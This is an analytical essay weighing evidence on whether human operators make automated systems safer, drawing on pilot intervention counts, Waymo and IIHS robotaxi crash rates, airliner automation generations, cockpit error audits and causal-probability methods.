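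These accounts also help with a question that the 157,000 figure leaves open, which is how many of the crews' interventions prevented a crash. Holbrook's 48.8 million flights are all saves only if each would have crashed had the crew left the fault alone. Holbrook does not say this explicitly, but his phrase "intervene to keep flights safe" comes close, and readers who see the ratio without its footnotes will probably assume it. In the take-off and climb accounts, about a third of the outstanding ratings went with a bad consequence that the crew had avoided. In nearly 40% of those cases the consequence was straying from the intended track or height, and in more than a third it was extra workload. Avoiding these problems is part of flying well, and some could have been the first step towards an accident, but very few would have ended in one.

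Holbrook and colleagues found similar actions in recorded flight data. One crew reset its target speed and another slowed its descent, and both avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. Nobody would have filed a report about either. A crew that stayed too fast would usually have had time to slow down or could have gone round for another approach, so it would be an exaggeration to call these actions saves. They look more like early corrections that keep a flight well away from danger. Even a small share of true saves among 48.8 million flights would be a large number, but finding that share requires judging what would have happened without the crew, and the estimate includes no such judgement.

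Some interventions correct the crew's own errors. In the same audits, crews noticed and dealt with 52% of their errors in using the automation before those errors had any consequences. An aircraft without a crew would not have had those particular errors.

Holbrook also argues from history. No year since at least 1967 has had more than four aircraft losses per million flights, although most of the later advances in equipment and training had yet to come. He infers that people have contributed a great deal to safety throughout. The inference is weak, because jets of the 1960s already had spare engines and duplicated systems, and the loss rate has since fallen to well under one per million, which suggests that the later advances helped a lot. Holbrook himself says that separating the contributions is difficult, if not impossible.

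### Uber and the safest possible state

In 2016 Uber published its plans for an air-taxi service using small aircraft that take off and land vertically. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Uber argued that improving safety means understanding the causes of past crashes, and that pilot error is a leading cause of deaths. The company wrote that to reach "the safest possible operational state", operators would want the path that "realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible". NASA had an agreement with Uber to work on urban air transport, so the 2019 report criticised a partner.

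Holbrook and colleagues object that the conclusion assumes what it needs to show, that people make flying less safe overall. Neither Uber's plan nor NASA's own programme accounted for what pilots do every day to prevent accidents. Holbrook and colleagues argue that any prediction of an autonomous aircraft's safety that leaves this out is "inherently suspect". Barshi quotes Uber's sentence in his webinar and labels it "A Debatable Claim".

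The critics are right that the accident record leaves out the flights that pilots saved. Counting these interventions does not prove that autonomy would be more dangerous, and Holbrook and colleagues do not say that it does. They see studying what pilots do as a step towards building machines that could do it too.

Holbrook's ratio can still serve as a threshold. Suppose that taking pilots out of the cockpit had prevented all 310 accidents involving human error, and that the software replacing them had caused none of its own. Both assumptions are generous to Uber. Pilots would still have been worth keeping if more than 310 of their 48.8 million interventions, or about one in 157,000, prevented accidents that the software would not have prevented. That threshold seems low, but software deals well with many common faults, and nobody has measured how often it would fail where a pilot would succeed.

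The faults that matter most here are probably the ones no designer foresaw. PARC/CAST mentions a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that went out of control for a time near Perth in 2005. A software flaw had let data from a sensor already known to be faulty reach the flight computer and the autopilot. The aircraft's documents did not tell the crew what to do, so the pilots had to rely on their own knowledge and skill. Several airlines and manufacturers told the working group that failures without a checklist may be becoming more common as cockpit systems grow more interconnected. This impression came from interviews rather than a count, but it gives a reason to doubt that an aircraft with more software would need fewer rescues of this sort.

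Barshi also warns that engineers who design mainly against human error may take away the means by which operators correct the system. He thinks a "safety pilot" who has nothing to do until a rare emergency is badly placed to handle one, because people do not stay attentive for long when they are idle. Airlines and trainers that the working group interviewed also worried that pilots who mostly watch the automation get out of practice at flying by hand, though few could offer direct evidence.

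It is also unclear how far these figures apply to air taxis. Airline jets carry two professional pilots, fly between equipped airports and have several decades of accident statistics. Uber envisioned a new type of small aircraft making short trips over cities, with no accident record and no count of the problems pilots would have corrected.

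## The view that accident rates already include the saves

Uber had no accident record for its air taxis, so it argued from the causes of other people's crashes. Where a machine has already worked for a long time without an operator, a simpler method is to compare its accidents per mile or per flight with and without operators. Accidents that operators prevented are missing from the count with operators, which lowers that rate. The rate therefore includes every save, even if nobody has identified any of them.

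### What the comparison measures

Suppose a machine develops a fault that would end in an accident f times per million trips. Operators correct a share c of these faults, called the catch rate, and cause e accidents per million trips through their own mistakes. Then

accident rate with operators = f(1 − c) + e

accident rate without operators = f

difference = fc − e

The term fc is the number of accidents operators prevent per million trips, and e is the number they add. If f is 10, c is 0.9 and e is 2, the accident rate is 10 per million trips without operators and 3 with them, so operators prevent a net seven accidents per million trips. Subtracting one rate from the other gives this figure without needing c or e. This avoids Holbrook's difficulty that nobody can say how many of 48.8 million interventions prevented a crash. The calculation doesn't need the human-error share either.

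The method requires running the machine without operators for long enough to get the second rate. The difference between the rates measures what operators add only if the machine is the same in both cases. In practice, people usually compare a new machine with humans doing the job the old way. That is enough for a regulator choosing between the two, but it does not show what an operator would add to the new machine.

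### Waymo's driverless miles

The best evidence comes from robotaxis. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes both its driverless mileage and its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It includes crashes that were other people's fault.

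| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's small counts but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

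Waymo's advantage varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In crashes involving no other vehicle or road user, they had 2 where human drivers would have had 72. The advantage was much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, where they had 88 compared with 169 for human drivers. These collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them the other driver probably ran into the Waymo.

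The human benchmark starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. It raises the injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, drivers never report. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with a count of human crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

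Waymo's staff published these methods in peer-reviewed papers. A study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo was involved in all of this work, so the check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, is more valuable.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the institute, used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Many of these describe scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police, so the researchers read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, they judged that 159 would or might have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars accounted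 for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Their crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and their injury crash rate was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo cars ran into the back of another car at 0.09 times the human rate. They were hit from behind at 0.60 times the human rate, but the interval reached just past 1, so that improvement could be due to chance.

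Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on either benchmark, but in San Francisco the reduction is 90% on Waymo's figures and about 76% on those of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes multiplies a rate by about 1.5, which is enough to explain the smaller gap between the two benchmarks in Phoenix but leaves most of the gap in San Francisco unexplained. The rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets its taxis use, while Teoh and colleagues included the whole urban area.

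### Empty cars, average drivers and remote staff

Some of the fall in injuries has nothing to do with driving, because about half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect for driverless cars from all companies, using crashes that involved a clear injury, a tow or an airbag. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. That seems a good answer for crashes in general, but it does not make the injury percentages a good measure of driving skill.

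The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues regard this as a legitimate baseline, because it describes how people actually drive, but they warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". Including such drivers matters more when the result is applied to other work, because a sober, trained professional, such as an airline pilot or a control-room operator, is harder to outperform than the average motorist.

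Human operators also have some involvement in these miles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The software can request an agent's help when it encounters something confusing. The agents give advice and do not steer, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped car. Companies say their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) doubts this because of a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car. Hawkins (2026), in *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene*, reports that the companies do not disclose the number of interventions.

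If remote staff sometimes prevent crashes, their saves lower the driverless crash rate and make the software look safer than it would be without them. The comparison is still valid as long as Waymo keeps the staff, but the rate would mislead anyone who used it to justify removing them or having each agent cover 400 cars.

Other road users also prevent some accidents, which lowers the crash rate. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) quotes Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, who objects that crash data can miss unsafe behaviour that does not end in a collision. Federal investigators are looking into reports that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Austin. Each time a car does this and no child steps out, it adds to the mileage but not to the crash count. Human drivers benefit from the same luck, so the objection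 does not overturn the finding that Waymo cars crash less. But a fault that rarely kills could stay hidden in a good rate for years.

Waymo's figures compare its driverless cars with human drivers, so they are little help in estimating how much safer a safety driver would make those cars. That estimate would require crash rates for the same cars with and without safety drivers, and Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage. Its engineers have simulated what would have happened without their safety drivers' takeovers, but the simulations are judgements about individual cases and don't provide the second crash rate. Even with the missing mileage, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies tend to put safety drivers in the cars that are testing new software or new streets.

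Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so the institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, accounted for 50 of the 159 crashes in the institute's sample. It stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. At least one published comparison of crash rates does include Cruise. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Chen and Shladover compared four groups in San Francisco in 2024: Uber's ride-hailing cars, self-driving cars under human supervision, driverless Waymo cars and driverless Cruise cars. Most of the public evidence for driverless cars is still about Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president also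 warns that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Airliners by generation

No airline carries passengers without pilots, so there is no accident rate for pilotless airliners to compare with. The nearest substitute is to compare airliners with more and less automation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average of fatal accidents for each. The figures for the first two generations date from when those jets were disappearing from service, in the early 1980s and the late 2000s respectively, and those for the other two cover 2016 to 2025.

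| Generation | What was new in the cockpit | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, better terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire: computers carry out the pilots' commands and limit dangerous ones | 0.04 |

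The rate fell about sixtyfold. Airbus attributes part of the drop to regulation, training and safety culture, and airports and weather forecasts were also worse in 1975. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because they flew in the same decade, and the newer jets' rate is about a third of the older ones'.

Airbus also reports declines in the kinds of accident that particular systems were meant to prevent. Terrain warnings and navigation displays should reduce crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, and the rate of fatal accidents of this kind was 87% lower in the third generation of aircraft than in the second. Fly-by-wire limits should prevent loss of control, and the rate of fatal accidents from that cause was 91% lower in the fourth generation than in the third. General improvements in airlines or airports are unlikely to explain why the declines matched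 the hazards each new system was meant to address.

Accident rates also vary between aircraft of the same generation. The Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310 are both wide-bodied twin-engine jets of the early 1980s, and Airbus places both in generation 3. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers accidents since 1959, lists 0.13 fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft per million departures for the 767 and 1.89 for the A310. These rates are based on only three accidents for the 767 and nine for the A310, but the gap is far wider than the one between generations 3 and 4. Differences in which airlines flew the aircraft, where, and for how long must account for some of it.

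All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted for 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. One was a regional jet that collided with an army helicopter near Washington. The other two were cargo aircraft more than 30 years old, one of which lost an engine from its wing on take-off. Fly-by-wire would probably not have prevented that accident.

Airbus also has a commercial interest in the table, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two crashes in which MCAS pushed the nose down count against the older group. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, crashed with 260 deaths. Both manufacturers left it out because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Including it would raise the generation 4 rate only slightly, but the omission shows that even a simple count depends on rules about which accidents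 to include.

The figures do not answer the question about operators, because every flight in the table had pilots. Each rate is therefore f(1 − c) + e, and f remains unknown. Generation 4 has 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. If pilots cause no accidents and catch half of the dangerous faults, an unpiloted version would have 0.08 and would still be very safe. If they catch 999 in every 1,000, it would have 40, about sixteen times the rate of the first jets. The recorded rate fits both cases equally well. The figures do show that adding automation while keeping the pilots has made flying safer, but PARC/CAST found that designers rely on pilots to make up for known weaknesses, which is a reason not to extend that result to flights without pilots.

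### How many accident-free trips are enough

A manufacturer could settle the matter by flying without pilots and counting the accidents. The number of flights this would take is easy to work out. If the accident rate is r per flight and flights are independent, the chance of n flights in a row without an accident is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the manufacturer needs enough flights that a fleet as bad as r would have got through them unharmed no more than 5% of the time:

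e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

According to Airways' *IATA 2025 Safety Report*, IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, or roughly 2 in 10 million. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 15 million flights without a fatal accident. A thousand pilotless aircraft making five flights a day would need more than eight years to complete that many.

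The 15 million flights are a minimum. One fatal accident along the way raises the requirement to about 24 million, and two raise it to about 32 million. A good design could easily fail the test by bad luck. If pilotless aircraft were twice as safe as today's airliners, they would have only a 22% chance of completing 15 million flights without a fatal accident. At ten times as safe, the chance would be 74%. The calculation also holds only if the aircraft stays the same throughout, but manufacturers change software often, and strictly speaking each change that affects safety restarts the count. Waymo pools all its software versions because it lacks the miles to test each one separately, which is reasonable if new versions are never much worse than old ones.

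Driverless cars could produce a convincing rate so quickly because people crash cars often. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers are involved in 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one (3 divided by 0.21) would show a lower rate. Fatal crashes are much rarer. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but the human rate on the same kinds of road was about 0.022 per million, so average drivers would have been involved in only about one. Showing that Waymo's rate was lower would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo has driven further than that since, but that distance is enough only if there were no fatal crashes, and the company does not report deaths separately, saying it lacks the mileage for a statistical test.

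The requirement also applies separately to each new set of conditions. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, so it provides very little evidence of how Waymo's cars would do on a freeway or in a Minnesota winter. Even in the cities the company already serves, assessing rare dangers may take far more driving than the totals suggest.

For some events, we can't wait for enough accidents to measure a rate. No country has launched nuclear weapons on a false warning in the little over 60 years that early-warning systems have been running. Dividing 3 by 60 gives an upper limit of about 5% a year, so this record can't rule out a rate that would make a launch more likely than not within 14 years. Years are also a poor unit of exposure, because the danger lies in a handful of alarms, each with different equipment, people on duty and levels of tension between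 governments.

The second rate is the larger obstacle. No country is known to have let a warning system launch missiles with nobody able to stop it, and no one could responsibly try it. The zero on record comes from machines and officers working together, as the airline rates come from aircraft and pilots. It would be zero whether officers like Petrov had prevented several wars or other safeguards would have stopped every launch without them. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires examining the alarms one at a time.

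## The view that the missing cases do not all favour operators

Sceptics agree that accident investigators miss a great many saves, but they doubt that adding all the missing cases would favour operators. Reviews of individual flights and alarms show operators rescuing machines, but also machines rescuing operators, and mistakes that did no harm because nothing else went wrong.

### Errors that came to nothing

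Most of the evidence on harmless mistakes comes from Line Operations Safety Audits, the cockpit observations that also supplied Holbrook's figure for malfunctions. The University of Texas began developing the method with Delta Air Lines in 1994. Airlines promise crews confidentiality and no punishment, because pilots who fear consequences are on their best behaviour when watched. The audits define an error as anything the crew does or fails to do that departs from what they or the airline intended or expected. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) explains that observers classify errors by what they see the crew do, without considering the outcome, so the audits record mistakes that accident investigators never see.

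Most flights have at least one crew error. *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* (Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues) reports errors on 64% of the flights observed at three airlines in 1997 and 1998. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) gives about 80%, from a much larger set of audits at 25 airlines. For the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) recorded every departure from procedure that Berman could see from the spare cockpit seat, however small, including some that the circumstances may have justified.

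| | Audits, 1997–98 | Audits, 2002–06 | NASA study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights observed | about 320 | 4,532 | 60 |
| Errors or departures per flight | 1.8 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| Share that the crew caught | 36% | at most 55% | 18% |
| Share that led to another error or a less safe aircraft | 7% to 25%, depending on the airline | 25% | 11%, from about half the flights |

A "less safe aircraft" here means one that is, for example, too fast, off its track or wrongly set up because of something the crew did. In the 2002–06 audits, crews put the aircraft in such a state on a third of all flights. On 5% of flights the crew made an unstable approach, one outside the airline's limits for a safe landing. Only 5% of those crews broke off and tried again. The rest carried on, and anyone who looked only at the landing would see nothing wrong.

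Crews in the same audits missed or ignored about 45% of their errors, but only 25% of errors led to further trouble. So at least 20% of the errors, roughly 2,700, did no harm although nobody had dealt with them. Many of these must have been trivial. In other cases a machine made the lapse irrelevant. Dismukes and Berman describe pilots who forgot to call out that they were 1,000 feet from their assigned height, but the autopilot still levelled the aircraft at the right height. Helmreich and his co-authors tentatively suggest luck as another explanation.

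Whether an error is caught depends on the monitoring pilot's rank and on how visible the error is. In the NASA study, captains monitoring the other pilot caught 27.9% of that pilot's departures from procedure, and first officers in the same role caught 12.1%. Crews caught 25 of 33 failures of coordination with air traffic control but only one of 113 omitted cross-checks. The low figure for cross-checks matters for judging the catch rate because cross-checks are one way pilots are supposed to notice a machine's faults.

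The calculation that gives Holbrook's 157,000 interventions per accident can also be used against operators. If crews make an error on 80% of flights, they made errors on about 195 million of the 244 million departures in his table, or about 630,000 error-affected flights for each of the 310 accidents that involved human error. Most of those errors could never have caused a crash, so this ratio does not show that pilots are dangerous. But most of the malfunctions could not have caused one either, so a writer who quotes one ratio should quote the other.

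### Where the 68% comes from

Some reports say that crews make a potentially hazardous error on 68% of airline flights. The figure appears in a Brigham Young University press release, *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), and in a student newspaper article, The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Both quote Peter Madsen, a professor of organisational behaviour, who attributes the figure to unnamed "studies".

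The 68% figure most likely comes from the line audits, since it lies between the 64% of the early ones and the 80% of the later ones, but that is a guess. It does not come from Madsen's own research, which the press release was announcing. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used safety data from 64 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, not counts of errors made by observers in cockpits. The 64% is safer to quote because its origin is known.

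"Potentially hazardous" also overstates what the audits count. More than half the errors in the 1997–98 audits were deliberate departures from procedure, such as running a checklist from memory, and only 2% of those led to anything worse. Errors that came from a lack of knowledge or flying skill had consequences 69% of the time, but they made up only 5% of the total.

Madsen and his colleagues found that airlines learned from near misses that showed obvious signs of danger, such as a fire on board, but tended to overlook types that had not yet led to an accident, such as poor handling of the aircraft as it slowed down after landing. This supports the sceptics more directly, since an airline may learn nothing from a harmless operator error even when the error gets into its data.

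### Crews that repair their own mistakes

Merritt and Klinect give an example that an onlooker could easily mistake for a rescue from a faulty machine. A crew that should land on runway 26L enters 26R in the flight computer, and the cross-check misses the error. The autopilot turns towards the wrong runway. The pilots notice, disconnect it and fly to 26L by hand. They may have prevented an accident, but the automation was working correctly and steering to the runway they had entered.

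Observers saw a case of this kind in the 1997–98 audits. A controller had told a crew to level off at 22,000 feet. The captain pressed the altitude-hold button twice, which switched the function on and then off, and the aircraft flew through its assigned height. The captain then noticed and brought it back.

Such saves can be numerous and still add nothing to the case for keeping an operator. In the formula for the accident rate with operators, f(1 − c) + e, the last term covers accidents that operators cause. Suppose that operators make s mistakes per million trips that would end in an accident if nobody corrected them, and that they correct a share d. Then e = s(1 − d), and

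saves = fc + sd

net accidents prevented = fc − s(1 − d)

In the earlier example, f is 10, c is 0.9 and e is 2. Let s be 20 and d be 0.9. Operators then make 27 saves per million trips, but 18 of those correct their own mistakes. Another two mistakes go uncorrected, so the net gain is still seven accidents prevented. If operators made more mistakes but corrected enough of them that only two still went uncorrected, the number of saves would rise while the benefit stayed the same.

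The audits give some idea of how much of a crew's corrective work involves machines. Flights in the 2002–06 data met an average of 4.2 threats, the audits' word for complications from outside the crew. Bad weather and air traffic control each made up about a quarter of these threats, and trouble with the aircraft about 13%. About 30% of the unsafe aircraft states began with a threat that the crew had handled badly, and the other 70% began with crew errors that observers could not link to any threat.

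Sceptics can push this argument too far. A pilot who catches a mechanic's mistake or a controller's wrong instruction has corrected a person, not a machine. But software that replaced the pilot would still have to catch those mistakes, because the mechanic and the controller would remain. On Lion Air flight 043, for example, the mistakes lay in Boeing's design and in the repair, and a pilotless version of the aircraft would have had both. A comparison of operators with software should therefore leave out only the cases in which operators corrected their own errors.

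### Saves by machines

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a clear case of a machine rescuing its operator. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to compare the fighter's projected path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it takes over at the last instant and flies the recovery, though the pilot can override it. The Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2013 and put it on the F-35 in 2019.

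The system protects pilots who have lost consciousness under high acceleration, lost their sense of which way is up, or concentrated so hard on a target that they forgot the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports an Air Force estimate that accidents in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of F-16 losses.

*Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how Auto GCAS rolled an F-16 upright and recovered it after a foreign pilot passed out during a training manoeuvre. At that time the Air Force credited the system with saving four pilots. In May 2020 Lockheed Martin announced a total of 10 pilots and nine F-16s, in a message that Defence Blog reproduced. The numbers differ presumably because one aircraft was a two-seater. This manufacturer's count is more than six years old and is not a current official figure.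 Squadrons have gone on using the system, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians servicing it in New Mexico in March 2026.

Lockheed Martin did not say in the message who certifies a save or by what test. The test hardly matters for an unconscious pilot, who could not have pulled up. A distracted pilot's case is harder to judge, because he might have looked up a moment later. But Auto GCAS waits until almost no time is left, so he would have had little chance to recover on his own. An activation is therefore good evidence of a save, though not proof.

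Airliners have systems that warn of the same two dangers, hitting the ground and hitting another aircraft. A ground-proximity system sounds an alarm when the aircraft is too close to terrain or closing on it too fast. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders and, if one comes too close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. On most airliners the pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre, so the crew and the system both help prevent the collision. If the pilots respond well, a pilots' union can count it as a skilled intervention and the manufacturer can count it as a success for the equipment. The line audits list TCAS alerts among the threats that crews have to manage, along with terrain and radio congestion. An analyst who counted well-managed threats as human successes would give the crew full credit for following TCAS instructions.

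A count of warnings would not give the number of accidents prevented either, because some warnings are false alarms and others come when the crew has already seen the problem. Airbus's comparison of crashes into terrain across aircraft generations is better evidence that ground-proximity systems prevent accidents.

A machine's save usually leaves a log because its designers had to define in advance what would trigger the machine. Auto GCAS follows a written rule about the projected path and the ground, and when it fires, the aircraft can store the time, height and speed. Engineers can later replay those numbers without the recovery to estimate what would have happened. A pilot who eases out of a dive five seconds earlier doesn't trigger the rule. Flight recorders keep the movement of the controls, but as Helmreich and his co-authors point out, recorder data don't show why something happened.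 The recording of the pilot's save looks like ordinary flying.

Machines also tend to act last. Auto GCAS activates when every other defence has failed, while good operators act earlier, so a comparison of logged saves will favour machines even if operators prevent more accidents.

But machines also do work that goes unrecorded. Nobody records a save when the autopilot levels off after a forgotten call, or when a fly-by-wire computer limits a clumsy command. A tally of pilots rescued by an automatic recovery system also leaves out the recoveries it started when it should not have and the crashes it failed to stop. The records for operators and machines are both incomplete, and nobody has shown which are missing more.

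### When every good outcome counts as evidence

The remaining objection is to the theory behind the first view. If safety means that things go right, and they nearly always do, then nearly everything operators do will seem to confirm that they keep the system safe. M. Dominic Cooper, a psychologist who runs a safety consultancy, made the most sweeping version of this criticism. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) groups Hollnagel's Safety-II with two related movements, Human and Organizational Performance and Safety Differently, as the "New-View".

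Cooper argues that their main ideas are untested propositions. He found no peer-reviewed study showing that any of these ideas reduces injuries, and he found that they offer no practical methods of their own. He says that their followers use the traditional methods they criticise when they deal with an actual hazard. He also objects to the definitions, including Hollnagel's definition of Safety-II as the ability to succeed under expected and unexpected conditions alike. In Cooper's view, this describes a means of reaching a goal and not the condition of being safe. Hollnagel has also changed the wording regularly. Cooper does not accept that seeing people as a solution was a discovery, because safety law and traditional practice already saw them that way.

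Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised Safety-II on different grounds in her 2020 essay *Safety-III*. She argues that Safety-I, the approach Hollnagel says he is improving on, bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. They look for hazards while a system is still being designed and add controls against them, rather than only waiting for accidents and removing the causes. Leveson also holds that an accident can result from interactions between parts that each work as specified, so an organisation could study its successes closely and still miss a combination that will cause an accident. She doesn't blame operators, because she sees their mistakes as largely products of the system's design, and her remedy is to redesign the system.

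Some of these criticisms have good answers. Hollnagel and his followers present Safety-II as an addition to the study of failures, so they need not claim that traditional safety engineering is worthless. Cooper notes that Hollnagel does not count Safety-II as part of the New View, so it is unfair to blame it for everything the other two movements say. Cooper's demand for proof of fewer injuries is reasonable on a building site but much harder to meet in airline flying, where accidents are rare. Most traditional measures would struggle to meet it there too.

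Another, weaker reply is that Safety-II is a new perspective and not a new discipline or practice, as Hollnagel and a co-author say in a passage that Cooper quotes. That may excuse the lack of methods, but a perspective cannot turn out to be false. Anyone who uses it to argue about how many operators an aircraft needs is making a factual claim and has to support it with evidence.

Some researchers are now trying to record the missing cases. In *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, Billman, Hobbs and colleagues surveyed two groups of airline pilots, 25 and 65 people, about ordinary flights. Relatively few flights had gone exactly to plan, and the pilots routinely anticipated changes and adapted. Surveys like this provide a method, but pilots can report only what they noticed. Crews in the audits missed or ignored 45% of their errors, so a survey will tend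 to record more of the pilots' adaptations than their lapses.

Continental Airlines' experience with line audits supports parts of both positions. Its first full audit, in 1996, found problems with checklists and no clear rule on when to abandon an approach. The airline set up committees to work on the findings and gave all its pilots a day's training. According to its safety director, a second audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches outside the limits. The audits revealed problems without a crash, so studying ordinary flights was worthwhile, as Hollnagel would expect. But the auditors counted errors and the airline tried to reduce them, which is what Cooper means by traditional methods.

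The choice of theory makes the most difference for deliberate departures from procedure. Helmreich and his co-authors took the 2% with consequences as a sign that pilots show good judgement about which rules to break. A follower of Hollnagel could call the same departures adaptations. Later figures are less favourable to pilots. Flight Safety Foundation reports that James Klinect, who helped develop the audits, found at least one deliberate departure on 49% of flights. Crews with none made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, those with one made 3.9, and those with two or more made 7.5. All the flights met about the same number of threats, so the rule-breakers' extra errors were not simply a result of harder flights.

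Breaking rules may not cause the other errors. A careless crew might do both, and an observer who has spotted one lapse may look harder for the next. Still, scoring these flights by outcome would not have revealed the pattern, because nearly all of them ended well. The claim that operators keep a system safe can be tested only by first specifying which dangers they should catch, then checking how often they catch them.

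## Would the accident have happened without the operator?

To measure a catch rate, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened in each case if the operator had not intervened. Usually the best available estimate is a probability.

### The probability of necessity

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, defined the relevant probability in 1999. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both did occur. Epidemiologists use it to ask whether a patient would have fallen ill without some exposure, and courts use it to ask whether a company's product caused an injury. For operators, the cause is the intervention and the outcome is a safe ending:

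probability of necessity = P(accident if the operator had not acted, given that the operator acted and no accident followed)

An intervention with a probability of 1 was certainly a save, and one with a probability of 0 made no difference. Most lie in between. Adding the probabilities gives the expected number of saves, so nobody has to decide whether each intervention was a save. A thousand interventions with a probability of 0.005 each, for example, can be expected to include about five saves.

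Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how narrowly data can bound this probability. Even a complete log of every flight, with every intervention and outcome, is consistent with any value from 0 to 1. To narrow that range, an analyst also needs to know the accident rate that the same flights would have had if nobody had intervened.

Let A be the recorded accident rate, A₀ the rate if operators had never intervened, and B the rate of accidents on trips where operators did not intervene, all per million trips. Translated into these terms, Tian and Pearl's result is

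A₀ − A ≤ saves per million trips ≤ A₀ − B

Without interventions there would have been A₀ accidents. B of them happened on trips where nobody intervened, so the other A₀ − B would have happened on trips where an operator did intervene. Operators prevented all of these except at most A − B, because that is how many trips with an intervention ended in an accident.

The machine in the earlier example had 10 accidents per million trips without operators and 3 with them. Suppose one of the 3 came from a fault nobody reacted to, and the other 2 from interventions that went wrong. Operators then prevented between 7 and 9 accidents per million trips. If they intervened on 1,000 of the million trips, the average probability of necessity was between 0.7% and 0.9%. If interventions never cause accidents, the lower figure in each range is exact.

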